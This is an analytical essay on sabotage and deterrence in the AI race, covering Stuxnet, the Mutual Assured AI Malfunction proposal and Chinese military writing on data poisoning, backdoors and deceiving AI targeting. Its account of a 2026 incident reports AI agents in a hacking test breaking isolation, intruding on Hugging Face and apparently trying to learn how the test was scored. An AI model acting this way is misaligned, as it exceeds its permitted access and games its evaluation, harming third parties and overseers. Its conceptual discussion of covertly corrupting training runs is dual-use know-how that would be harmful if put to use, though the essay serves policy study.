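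The attack destroyed about one in nine of the almost 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but whether this delayed Iran depends on whether one looks at the centrifuge programme or at uranium production. In an update of February 2011, Albright and colleagues called the effect "significant" and said that it had rattled the Iranians, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). According to a longer extract in *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow the plant's expansion. It did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium, the extract adds, because Iran took steps to maintain and even raise production. A later study by the Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the plant got more product from each unit of uranium it fed in after the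 attack than before, though by the autumn of 2011 that ratio was back to about its level of summer 2009.

These findings are compatible, because a plant that loses machines can run the remaining ones harder or more carefully and still meet its target for the year, even as its planned expansion is delayed. Nobody knows how fast Natanz would have grown without Stuxnet, so any figure for the total delay is a guess. The worked example of the race between two competitors assumed that sabotage which wastes a quarter of the leader's effort lowers its output by a quarter, but at Natanz the loss of a ninth of the machines did not reduce output.

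Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It then spread well beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company identified it in June 2010. Zetter argues that the damage continued after discovery, because Iranian engineers could no longer be sure whether a fault was ordinary or the result of sabotage.

### The Farewell dossier and the pipeline that may not have exploded

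Accounts of Stuxnet often mention an older story. In the early 1980s, a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell gave France thousands of pages on the Western technology that Moscow was stealing. France shared them with the United States, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) arranged for Soviet buyers and thieves to obtain defective goods. In the best-known version, these included control software that worked properly at first, then raised the pressure in a Siberian gas pipeline until it exploded in 1982.

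The claim that sabotaged software blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 rests mainly on a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force who worked at the White House at the time. Gus Weiss, the official who proposed passing defective technology to the Soviet Union, had written earlier that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, but he did not describe an explosion caused by software. After Reed's book appeared, a retired KGB officer from the region said that the 1982 blast he remembered came from poor construction. The political scientist Thomas Rid later judged the evidence too thin to count the case as a proven attack. The United States very probably did pass defective technology to the Soviet Union, but the pipeline explosion is unproven.

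Some writers nevertheless treat the pipeline story as settled. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list the disaster among precedents for peacetime sabotage and ask whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data on which Chinese AI systems train. They think such an operation would probably not amount to a use of force. It might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but only if it coerced China in matters that China is entitled to decide for itself, which would depend on the attackers' aim. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could be legal, but say they are not advocating one. Their legal reasoning does not depend on the pipeline story, but citing it makes this kind of sabotage look better tested than it is.

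### The subversive trilemma

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a general explanation of why secret operations tend to disappoint. He defines subversion as secretly getting into a system that somebody else designed and using it against its owner, as hackers do with computers and spies do with institutions. Subversion looks cheaper and safer than war, but keeping it secret takes a great deal of work, and the operation usually fails once the victim finds out.

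Maschmeyer measures an operation by its speed (the time from its start to its effects), its intensity (how badly it hurts each target and how many targets it reaches) and the attacker's control over the system and the consequences. Improving one tends to worsen the other two. A team in a hurry has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Doing more damage requires wider access, which gives more people a chance to notice. Keeping control takes months of preparation and usually means limiting the operation's scale. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three, and he argues that pursuing intensity and control together slows an operation to "a glacial pace".

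Maschmeyer tested the theory on five disruptive Russian cyber operations against Ukraine and found that it held. Ewbank (2025), reviewing his later book, describes how he extends the theory to Cold War covert action. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that the conclusion that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations can serve many purposes but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

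| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About four years from the first known preparations to the heavy losses | About 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges | Close at first, then lost when the virus spread abroad |
| Fast16 | Unknown, but support for up to ten software builds suggests years of work | Unknown | Close, with narrow triggers and no spread beyond the local network |
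| Farewell pipeline | Unclear | Very high, if the explosion happened | Weak, since the Soviet side decided where to install the software and when to use it |

Stuxnet fits Maschmeyer's theory well. The attackers gave up speed and limited the damage to keep the operation secret, and they still lost control when the virus spread too far. Fast16 shows the same preference for control, but nobody can say how much intensity its makers gave up without knowing whether it delayed a weapon by a week or by years. The pipeline case can't count for or against the theory while it is unclear what happened. Any such test is also biased because it includes only operations that have been discovered. Fast16 escaped public notice for more than a decade and researchers came across it through a leak, so other successful operations may remain hidden, and these would be the most likely exceptions to the theory.

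Time may be the tightest constraint on sabotaging AI. If a competitor six months behind started planning an operation like Stuxnet today, the models it wanted to damage would be obsolete long before the operation had any effect. It could act faster if it already had a spy inside the rival company, as there seems to have been among the engineers fast16 deceived.

### How far the precedents apply to AI training

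SentinelLABS calls fast16 an early example of attacks on very expensive calculations of national importance, such as those in physics, cryptography and nuclear research. Training a frontier model resembles these calculations. It ties up costly machines for weeks, and nobody can check the arithmetic by hand. Thousands of chips run copies of the same software, so a corrupted component could produce the same error on all of them, and moving the job to other machines in the data centre would not help. A disappointing result also has many possible causes other than sabotage.

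The closest parallel may be the experiments before a large training run, in which developers try new methods on small models and keep the ones that work. If an intruder made a good method appear to fail, the researchers might waste weeks trying to fix it, as Albright imagines Iran's engineers doing with their design, or they might drop it. If they dropped it, there would be no damaged model to examine, and the company would not know it had lost an improvement.

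Training tolerates numerical errors better than the simulation of an explosion does. A simulation calculates each moment from the one before, with nothing to correct a wrong figure. In training, the program measures the model's mistakes on real text at every step, so later steps can often correct earlier errors. Fast16's form of tampering might have very little effect on training. Adam, a method that many developers use to adjust a model's weights, scales each adjustment relative to the typical size of recent ones, so if malware shrank all the underlying figures to a tenth, the adjustments would be almost the same. To do lasting harm, an attacker would need errors that kept making the model worse, which takes a better understanding of training than multiplying numbers does.

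AI developers can also test what they are building, whereas Iran could not set off a bomb to check whether a simulation was right. On any day of a training run, a company can copy the model to computers elsewhere and give it problems to solve. If the results look bad, it can restart from an earlier saved copy. This removes the effect of a bad batch of data or a brief intrusion, but it doesn't help if the corrupted software is still on the machines.

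The attackers would also have trouble keeping their tools working as the target's software changed. Fast16 recognised particular sequences of instructions in commercial programs, and its makers had to prepare new patterns for each build. AI companies write much of their training software themselves and change it constantly, so a tool made for this month's version might find nothing to alter in the next. Staying effective may therefore be harder than it was in Iran, but getting in may be easier, because AI companies cannot isolate their staff and systems to the same degree as Natanz, which kept its control computers off the internet.

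Finally, Iran had one national programme, so its engineers could not compare their results with those of a friendly competitor. The United States has at least five leading AI developers and China has several. If a method failed at one company but worked at the others, the first company's engineers would have reason to suspect their own systems. Sabotage of a single company would also leave the rest of the country's industry running, so these precedents offer weaker support for deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To hold back a whole country, an attacker would have to run several operations at once or corrupt something that all the developers use, and by Maschmeyer's reasoning either would raise the risk of discovery.

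## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

The threat of sabotage, even if nobody carries it out, might persuade a government not to start an AI project or to accept limits on one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy based on this idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The strategy is named after Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither nuclear power would attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

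### The argument step by step

The argument for MAIM, like the case for racing, starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, puts less weight on any particular weapon than on how quickly such a state could invent new ones.

Rivals could not rely on promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured if the United States said its system was only for peaceful use. Even a state with good intentions might lose control of a superintelligence it built. Hendrycks and Khoja think this prospect would alarm even that state's allies.

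The urgency comes from what the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. American and Chinese developers are only months apart, but if research suddenly ran at machine speed, the side that was slightly ahead might gain a lead the other could never close. A state that waited for proof of its rival's success would therefore act too late.

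The argument also requires that rivals be able to interfere. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, and they are so large and give off so much heat that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its research.

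If this is right, states will sabotage a project that threatens them before it can succeed, and a government that foresees this will not try to gain sole control. According to Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the argument assumes that China prefers the risk of war to American domination and that the United States prefers slower AI development to a war with China. Both governments would then accept slower progress and keep the present balance of power.

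MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, because a state would act before its rival's project is complete rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They expect MAIM to hold for some years at most, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable system.

The proposal arranges the possible actions in an escalation ladder, from mild and secret to severe and open. Spying comes first, since a state has to know what its rival is doing.

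| Step | What the attacker does | What the target would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the rival's progress | Nothing, unless it catches the spy |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades training runs | At most, that something has gone wrong |
| Open cyberattack | Disables computers in data centres | That somebody has attacked it, and perhaps who |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power supply | That it is under attack, and usually by whom |
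| Wider hostilities | Attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI | That it is in a larger conflict |

In his essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, sees two uses for the ladder. It gives the target a chance to back down at each step, and it lets an attacker unsure of its methods find out whether the milder ones are enough. MIRI published the essay as his own view rather than the institute's.

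### A prediction and a recommendation

Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper does not make clear whether it predicts what states will do or advises them what to do. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on their essay conceded that it could have been clearer. On this reader's account, the paper predicts that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and will want to if the gap between them grows too wide. It then recommends that states keep their projects open to attack even if technology makes hiding or protecting them easier.

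Under the proposal, states would tell each other which kinds of project they consider intolerable, agree on the order of the steps in the escalation ladder, and allow some inspection. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival took it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) notes that the proposal also calls for states to build data centres in rural areas, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

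Even if the prediction is right, the recommendation could fail. States might sabotage each other constantly and secretly, without agreed limits and without becoming any safer. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something like this if governments do nothing. They argue for MAIM on the grounds that sabotage is coming anyway and rules would make it less dangerous. This argument depends heavily on the prediction, because a government that doubts it has little reason to leave its data centres exposed.

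Other researchers who worry about an AI race have mixed views of the idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tentatively include "carefully crafted deterrence measures" among the possible alternatives to racing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares a world of mutual sabotage threats with three other futures. It counts slower AI development and the limited need for cooperation as advantages, but rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of war as high. It rates both risks as low under an internationally agreed halt, the future its researchers favour.

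### Whether a state can see its rival's progress

A state that wants to stop a dangerous project has to recognise it in time. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, considers this requirement the proposal's most serious weakness. He says the paper relies mainly on computing power, chips and data centres, which a foreign intelligence agency can count. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and better use of data, which leave much less physical evidence. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them.

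Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that a superintelligence project was under way, and order sabotage. Or it might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. Since missing a real project could be fatal, a frightened government would lean towards attacking on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might decide to strike first.

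Monitoring rivals is harder for several other reasons. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, often at several sites. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate because their government can monitor its citizens more freely, although many of these companies publish their models' weights. A spy who learns how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to build it, and the rival cannot tell whether the spy came to check its progress or to steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage also has a good reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

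Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but deny that this counts against MAIM. They argue that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and regular talks to reduce it. This answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but doesn't show that MAIM would work, because a threat to sabotage only dangerous projects would do little to deter them if nobody can tell which projects are dangerous.

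The original paper suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. A state could instead threaten targets it can already find, including ones unconnected with dangerous AI, but he knows of no precedent for that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with ordinary espionage and move on to inspections as both sides come to prefer them to an unrestrained race. That is possible, but the system would then be weakest at the start.

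### Whether sabotage would hold a project back for long

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. The state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere, and it may learn to use many smaller sites or well-protected ones. In a nuclear war, by contrast, each side can be nearly certain that its missiles will get through.

According to Abecassis, developers would probably notice interference with a training run and go back to a saved copy. Malicious software that destroys hardware, like Stuxnet, would have to reach many kinds of machine belonging to different organisations, and the owners could switch off the power before it spread to them all. Missiles and drones would also struggle to reach all the machines, and they would start an open conflict. In the simulated crises he had taken part in, players representing the United States and China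 often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. He had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development, though he admits that this is a small sample.

Delay may not be enough to deter a state. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the state, the project costs 10, and giving up is worth 0. If sabotage would end the project with probability p, the expected value of going ahead is 100 × (1 − p) − 10, so the state will give up only if p is above 90 per cent. If the state values success at 1,000 because it expects world dominance, p must be above 99 per cent.

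In the same calculation, if a rival could also impose a loss of 50 whether or not the project succeeded, for instance by attacking ports or power stations, a 40 per cent chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter it when success is worth 100. Strategists call the threat to make an action fail *deterrence by denial* and the threat to impose harm even if it succeeds *deterrence by punishment*. Abecassis notes that they often regard denial as more stable. He fears that sabotage alone is too weak for denial, so MAIM would have to depend on punishment, with a much greater risk of escalation.

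Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raise a related objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halts its own programme loses essentially as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. It may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. The incentive to continue is even stronger if the rival will not stop. If the rival wins whenever the state gives up or fails, and that outcome is worth −100, the threshold in the example rises from 90 to 95 per cent.

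Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. If a state keeps pursuing it, rivals can push that state towards safer methods by reserving their heaviest threats for the riskiest ones, above all an intelligence recursion. The state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused to negotiate and hardened its sites despite repeated warnings, everyone would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would continue regardless of such a response.

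This reply lowers the standard that MAIM has to meet. A state that wants more time would benefit from slowing a rival and making its research more expensive, and a slower race might leave room for safety work. But neither Hendrycks and Khoja nor their critics offer evidence that sabotage could produce the assured malfunction in the proposal's name.

### Where the red line would lie

Deterrence usually depends on a red line, an action that the other side knows will bring a response. Everybody would recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development has no equally obvious moment. A state could therefore approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed to justify attacking it. Wildeford and Delaney call this salami slicing.

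The clearest red line Hendrycks has offered is the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could react. A permitted use, such as an AI that writes software on its own, might be very close to a decisive weapon. An earlier line would prohibit too much, because a company that trains a better programming model for ordinary reasons also gets one that is better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. A foreign government would know even less. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably visible already, given how much engineers rely on coding agents. If so, governments have watched AI approach this line without treating any step so far as a cause for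 sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja dispute the timing, writing that most projections have the step from recursion to superintelligence taking months or years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Courts also apply imprecise standards, such as "reasonable". Over time, inspections could let states agree on earlier and more exact limits.

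The comparison with power networks is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows whether the threat of retaliation is what has kept foreign hackers from shutting down the American grid. A blackout is also immediately visible to everyone, whereas a change in how a company runs its research happens inside its own computers. Even if recursion took months, an operation prepared as slowly as Stuxnet would come too late, so a state would probably need hidden access to its rival's systems long before anyone crossed the threshold for sabotage. The rival would struggle to distinguish that access from the start of an attack.

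Abecassis proposes moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large numbers in data centres. Foreign governments can monitor both, and both come well before the dangerous point. The drawback is that states would also give up, or at least postpone, many harmless uses of advanced AI.

### The danger of starting a war

RAND researchers have also studied what might follow an attack. Rehman and his colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, and they call the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". In a 2025 RAND working paper, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risks of preventive attack in a race for advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper when expressing doubt that nuclear powers would fight over AI research.

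Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of escalation would weaken the threat of sabotage. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a Chinese leader would have to weigh that before ordering an attack on an American AI company. He might accept some chance of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, so MAIM would require governments to start seeing the training as the aggressive act.

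Hendrycks and Khoja expect that change. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930, but people accepted it once the weapons existed. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage against it as self-defence. They also expect the risk of war to be greater without MAIM, because a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it saw no other way to interfere. An escalation ladder that starts with mild steps gives such a government options short of war.

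Governments that stay calm about superintelligence will probably not risk a war to stop it, so rivals will not believe their threats. Panic would make the threats credible, but a mistaken report could then set off an attack. Stable deterrence requires leaders who fear superintelligence enough to act against it but still wait for good evidence. Nuclear powers have managed something similar for decades, though with weapons they could count and test.

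### A threat that must be known and a weapon that must be hidden

Covert degradation is poorly suited to deterrence. To deter a rival, a state has to convince it that a dangerous project will fail, but secretly degrading the rival's model requires keeping it from suspecting anything. If the sabotage goes undetected, the rival thinks it has had a disappointing training run, adjusts its methods and tries again, as determined as before.

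In the calculation above, the rival acts on its own estimate of p. If sabotage has a 95 per cent chance of stopping its project but the rival thinks the chance is 20 per cent, it will go ahead. A state with no access to its rival's systems could also bluff, deterring the rival by persuading it that the access existed.

A state could announce that it is able and willing to corrupt dangerous AI projects without saying how or where, much as a tax authority publicises its audits but does not say whom it will pick. A rival that took this seriously would have to doubt every result. Iranian engineers reportedly lost confidence in this way after Stuxnet was discovered, but they had seen the broken centrifuges, and a third party had found and published the code. An announcement alone would be much less convincing, especially from a government with an obvious interest in exaggerating.

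A state that proved it could sabotage a rival's AI project would risk losing the ability to do so. If it showed the rival the altered weights or the poisoned data, the rival would search for the way in and close it, and might find other operations in the process. A missile can be displayed without becoming less dangerous, but a hidden weakness in a computer system is normally useful only until the owner learns of it. The state would therefore have to choose between keeping its access and making its threat believable. An agency that had spent years getting inside a competitor would be reluctant to give up that access to issue a warning.

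Covert sabotage is poorly suited to the early steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja want those steps to communicate rising discomfort, and describe early escalation as a message that the rival has crossed a line. Secret sabotage can send that message only if the saboteur reveals it, privately or publicly, and the two governments are then in an open dispute about an attack that has already happened. A state that wanted to send a warning could instead use a small, open cyberattack, which would be less ambiguous and would not sacrifice its best access to the rival's systems.

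A public threat would also make people more likely to mistake ordinary failures for sabotage. If a rival had announced that it would corrupt dangerous projects, a company whose model performed badly for unrelated reasons might blame the rival, and the company's government might retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. This is right for denial alone, since a company deciding whether to spend ten billion dollars on a training run cares about the chance that somebody will ruin it. But the rest of the proposal calls for states to make demands, respond to each other's steps and back down when the other side complies, and for that the target has to know whom it is dealing with. If the target made concessions to one rival when a third country had carried out the sabotage, the concessions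 would not end it.

Covert degradation therefore better suits a state that has given up on deterrence and only wants its rival to fall behind. Such a state gains most if the victim never finds out, and it has no reason to negotiate over red lines. A government that starts out seeking deterrence could drift into covert degradation, since each successful secret operation would make it more tempting to carry out another and more awkward to admit what it had done.

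### Accidents that look like attacks

Wildeford and Delaney warned that AI would make attribution harder. An AI system could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers, or a swarm of systems might attack with no clear operator. Events in 2026 partly supported this warning. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets for developers worldwide. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to stay isolated from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward.

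The order of events matters for attribution. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

No government treated these accidents as acts of war, and the company that suffered most was American. If the agents had broken into a Chinese developer instead, investigators there would have found that hundreds of coordinated attackers had entered a system that held models and training data. Even if they had correctly traced the attack to OpenAI, they would have been wrong to draw the obvious conclusion that the United States was sabotaging Chinese AI. Technical evidence can show where an attack came from, but it is much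 less useful for determining whether anybody intended it.

A real saboteur could exploit the same uncertainty. A state could attack a competitor through an AI agent and, if caught, blame a test that had gone wrong, an excuse that would have sounded far-fetched before 2026. The best protection for an innocent developer is probably to publish a detailed account quickly and let outsiders check it, as OpenAI did when it released a technical report on the Hugging Face incident alongside METR's investigation. A foreign government might still not believe such an account in a crisis.

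The United States and China have taken a first step towards handling such cases. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026, according to Axios. The Chinese statement, which The Express Tribune reported a day later, used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

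Such a channel would be most useful when one side notices an intrusion and the other knows it was an accident. The July incident shows how easily the other side can lack that knowledge. If a foreign government had asked on 17 July whether American agents were responsible, officials in Washington could have said in good faith that they knew of none, and three days later OpenAI would have proved them wrong. A guilty government would give the same answer. The channel would also not help against successful covert degradation, because a victim that hasn't noticed it has no reason to call.

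### What governments have adopted

No government appears to have announced a policy of MAIM. The United States has not even said publicly what it would do if another country attacked its AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign spies a top intelligence priority, but that no office is responsible for working out how to deter theft or sabotage. It adds that because private companies own the most advanced systems, a foreign government may reasonably conclude that attacking them carries an acceptable risk.

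Gekker and colleagues propose a policy in two parts. A detailed and largely classified document would guide American officials in responding to hostile acts such as the theft of weights, the sabotage of a data centre or pressure on a company's staff. A short public statement would warn other countries that such acts have consequences, including economic sanctions, without specifying the penalty for each act. The experts they consulted placed the policy among the ten most important priorities in AI security, but not among the ten most cost-effective.

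They write that the American government can usually find out who carried out a major cyber operation but has more trouble proving it to the public, so the attacker can go on denying it. A policy would have to settle in advance how the United States acts when it is confident and the accused government disputes the charge. Covert degradation is harder to attribute than the cases they have in mind, because the government would first have to establish that there had been an attack.

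This proposal conflicts with MAIM because Gekker and colleagues want other states to believe that sabotaging American AI would have severe consequences for them, while MAIM requires those states to remain willing and able to do it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher version of the protective approach, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides how far its research has progressed. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would leave open the possibility of an outright American victory. They add that any president who negotiated under a Chinese threat of sabotage might look weak at home.

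Claims about China's view of the proposal are largely guesswork. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend assuming that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. Abecassis is more cautious and calls for research into how the two countries differ in strategic culture and risk tolerance. Neither essay cites a Chinese official or strategist who has accepted or rejected MAIM, although the scheme depends on Beijing interpreting American threats as intended.

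## Chinese and American military writing on attacking an enemy's AI

Chinese and American officers and analysts have written openly about attacking an enemy's AI. Most of the Chinese writing that analysts abroad have reported is about fooling sensors, drones and targeting software during a war. Two American writers have called for corrupting the data used to train Chinese models, and one wants to start in peacetime.

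An article may express only its author's opinion, whereas doctrine is official guidance that commanders use to plan. A purchase shows that a buyer thought an idea was worth funding, but the product may never have worked. None of these is evidence that anyone has carried out an operation.

### Data, algorithms and computing power

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has discussed the weaknesses of AI for years. A 2020 article in its newspaper, PLA Daily, mainly warned about the risks of using AI in war. It said that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when fed toxic data, and that breaking into a potential enemy's systems and damaging them is normal in war. It also described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, because no great power dares to fall behind even while the technology is unreliable. The article did not propose a way to attack an enemy's AI.

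By May 2025 the same newspaper was treating these weaknesses as an opportunity. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an article from a PLA Daily series on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI is central. The PLA Daily article divided an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argued that the most reliable way to defeat it is to attack all three at once.

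Troops might attack the data by coating a vehicle so that it looks like a different one on radar and heat sensors, and fitting it with a device that imitates the other vehicle's engine vibrations. They might also slip junk or corrupted examples into the information the enemy collects. Attacks on algorithms exploit how a model makes decisions. Carefully made inputs can confuse it, and interfering with the signals it uses to measure success can make it search pointlessly. A drone that hunts for radars, for instance, might circle for hours over a cheap transmitter.

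"Hard" attacks on computing power use missiles or cyberattacks against data centres and the links between them. "Soft" attacks flood the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, so that the enemy's limited computers waste time on meaningless signals. Combining the methods makes sense because an army can normally check a suspect radar reading against a camera, but only if it has undamaged data and spare computing time.

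Most of these methods don't change the enemy's model itself. Defense One also mentions a 2024 study in which PLA researchers listed data pollution and backdoors among the soft methods. The study shows that Chinese military researchers know about these techniques, which is unsurprising because academics had published on them for years. Attacks on different targets also require very different kinds of access.

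| Target | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Example from military writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system in use on the battlefield | Shows it false objects or signals | Equipment within range of its sensors | Planting decoy guns |
| A military model in training | Plants false or mislabelled examples | Access to a laboratory, contractor or data store | Teaching enemy drones to misidentify American vehicles |
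| A frontier developer's general model | Corrupts its data, code or weights | A way into the company, or text that survives its filters | Filling the web with misleading names for American weapons |

The PLA Daily concept, as Defense One reports it, is mostly about systems in use on the battlefield. The strikes it proposes on data centres could hurt a frontier developer by disabling its computers, but they would not change what its model learns. Wang, Makanju and Shao write in *AI Warfare* that the idea of AI warfare remains loosely defined, and their own framework includes algorithms, training data, AI services and AI-generated content. A term this broad makes it easy to mistake evidence about decoys for evidence about sabotaged models.

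### What the Chinese army has practised and tried to buy

The Chinese exercises that Defense One describes all center on deception. In one, at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert, the defending commander scattered decoy guns across the range, along with false signatures of units and troops. The attackers' sensors and AI-assisted targeting classified these as real, and the attackers revealed their own positions by firing at them. The attackers seemed to have wiped out the defenders' artillery, but when the exercise stopped, they had lost more than half of their own firing units.

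In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 describes a way for unmanned underwater vehicles to ignore acoustic decoys when they attack a ship. Both the drills and the study prepare Chinese forces to resist deception as much as to practise it. Armies used decoys long before they had AI, and the trick at Zhurihe might have worked just as well on human gunners. Defense One concludes that the PLA treats an enemy's AI as a set of targets and "assigns work to hit each part", but newspaper articles and decoy drills don't establish that any unit has the job of corrupting models.

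Chinese companies sell equipment that fits the concept, including inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, camouflage that hides heat and radar signatures, and transmitters that generate false targets. Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin and RealAI offer software that tests AI models for weaknesses or guards them against tampering. Defense One notes that these defensive tools also build skills useful for attack. But a catalogue does not show who bought the products or how they were used.

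Better evidence on purchases comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The team found these in a larger set of procurement documents using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset.

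Some of the PLA's requests were for AI that could detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of jamming algorithms. Others were for a cyber defence platform that could deceive intruders and trace them to their source, and for AI tools that detect backdoors in computer networks. Under electronic warfare and cyber operations, Probasco and colleagues describe no requests for a way to corrupt an enemy's model.

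That absence is weak evidence, because the dataset contains only unclassified documents, and an army planning to poison a foreign company's training data would be unlikely to advertise for bids. Most of the requests also had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and we cannot tell from them whether any product worked or entered service. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings, because the requests are no longer online and the CSET report omits references to individual documents.

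Some Chinese sources claim more progress. According to Chinascope, a People's Daily article of 1 January 2026 described electronic warfare with AI as moving from experimental theory to active deployment. Lyle Goldstein, of the American think tank Defense Priorities, told the South China Morning Post that the Ukraine war and an American "hellscape" plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones in a conflict over Taiwan had been "wake-up calls" for the PLA. If Goldstein is right, Chinese officers write about fooling drones because they expect to face them, and their articles are little evidence of whether Beijing would want to damage an American chatbot.

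*Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (Military Times, 2026) quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University, who thinks China's public position on military AI is considerably more cautious than Western coverage tends to assume. She adds that Chinese academics openly admit that China cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States.

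In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, Colville discusses an August 2025 article by researchers from the Joint Staff of China's top military body. He warns that the PLA could have made it public to send a calculated signal or mislead readers. The same caution applies to the counter-AI articles. If they make American officers doubt their own targeting software, the PLA benefits even if it has no means of attacking that software.

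### Poisoned information and military decisions

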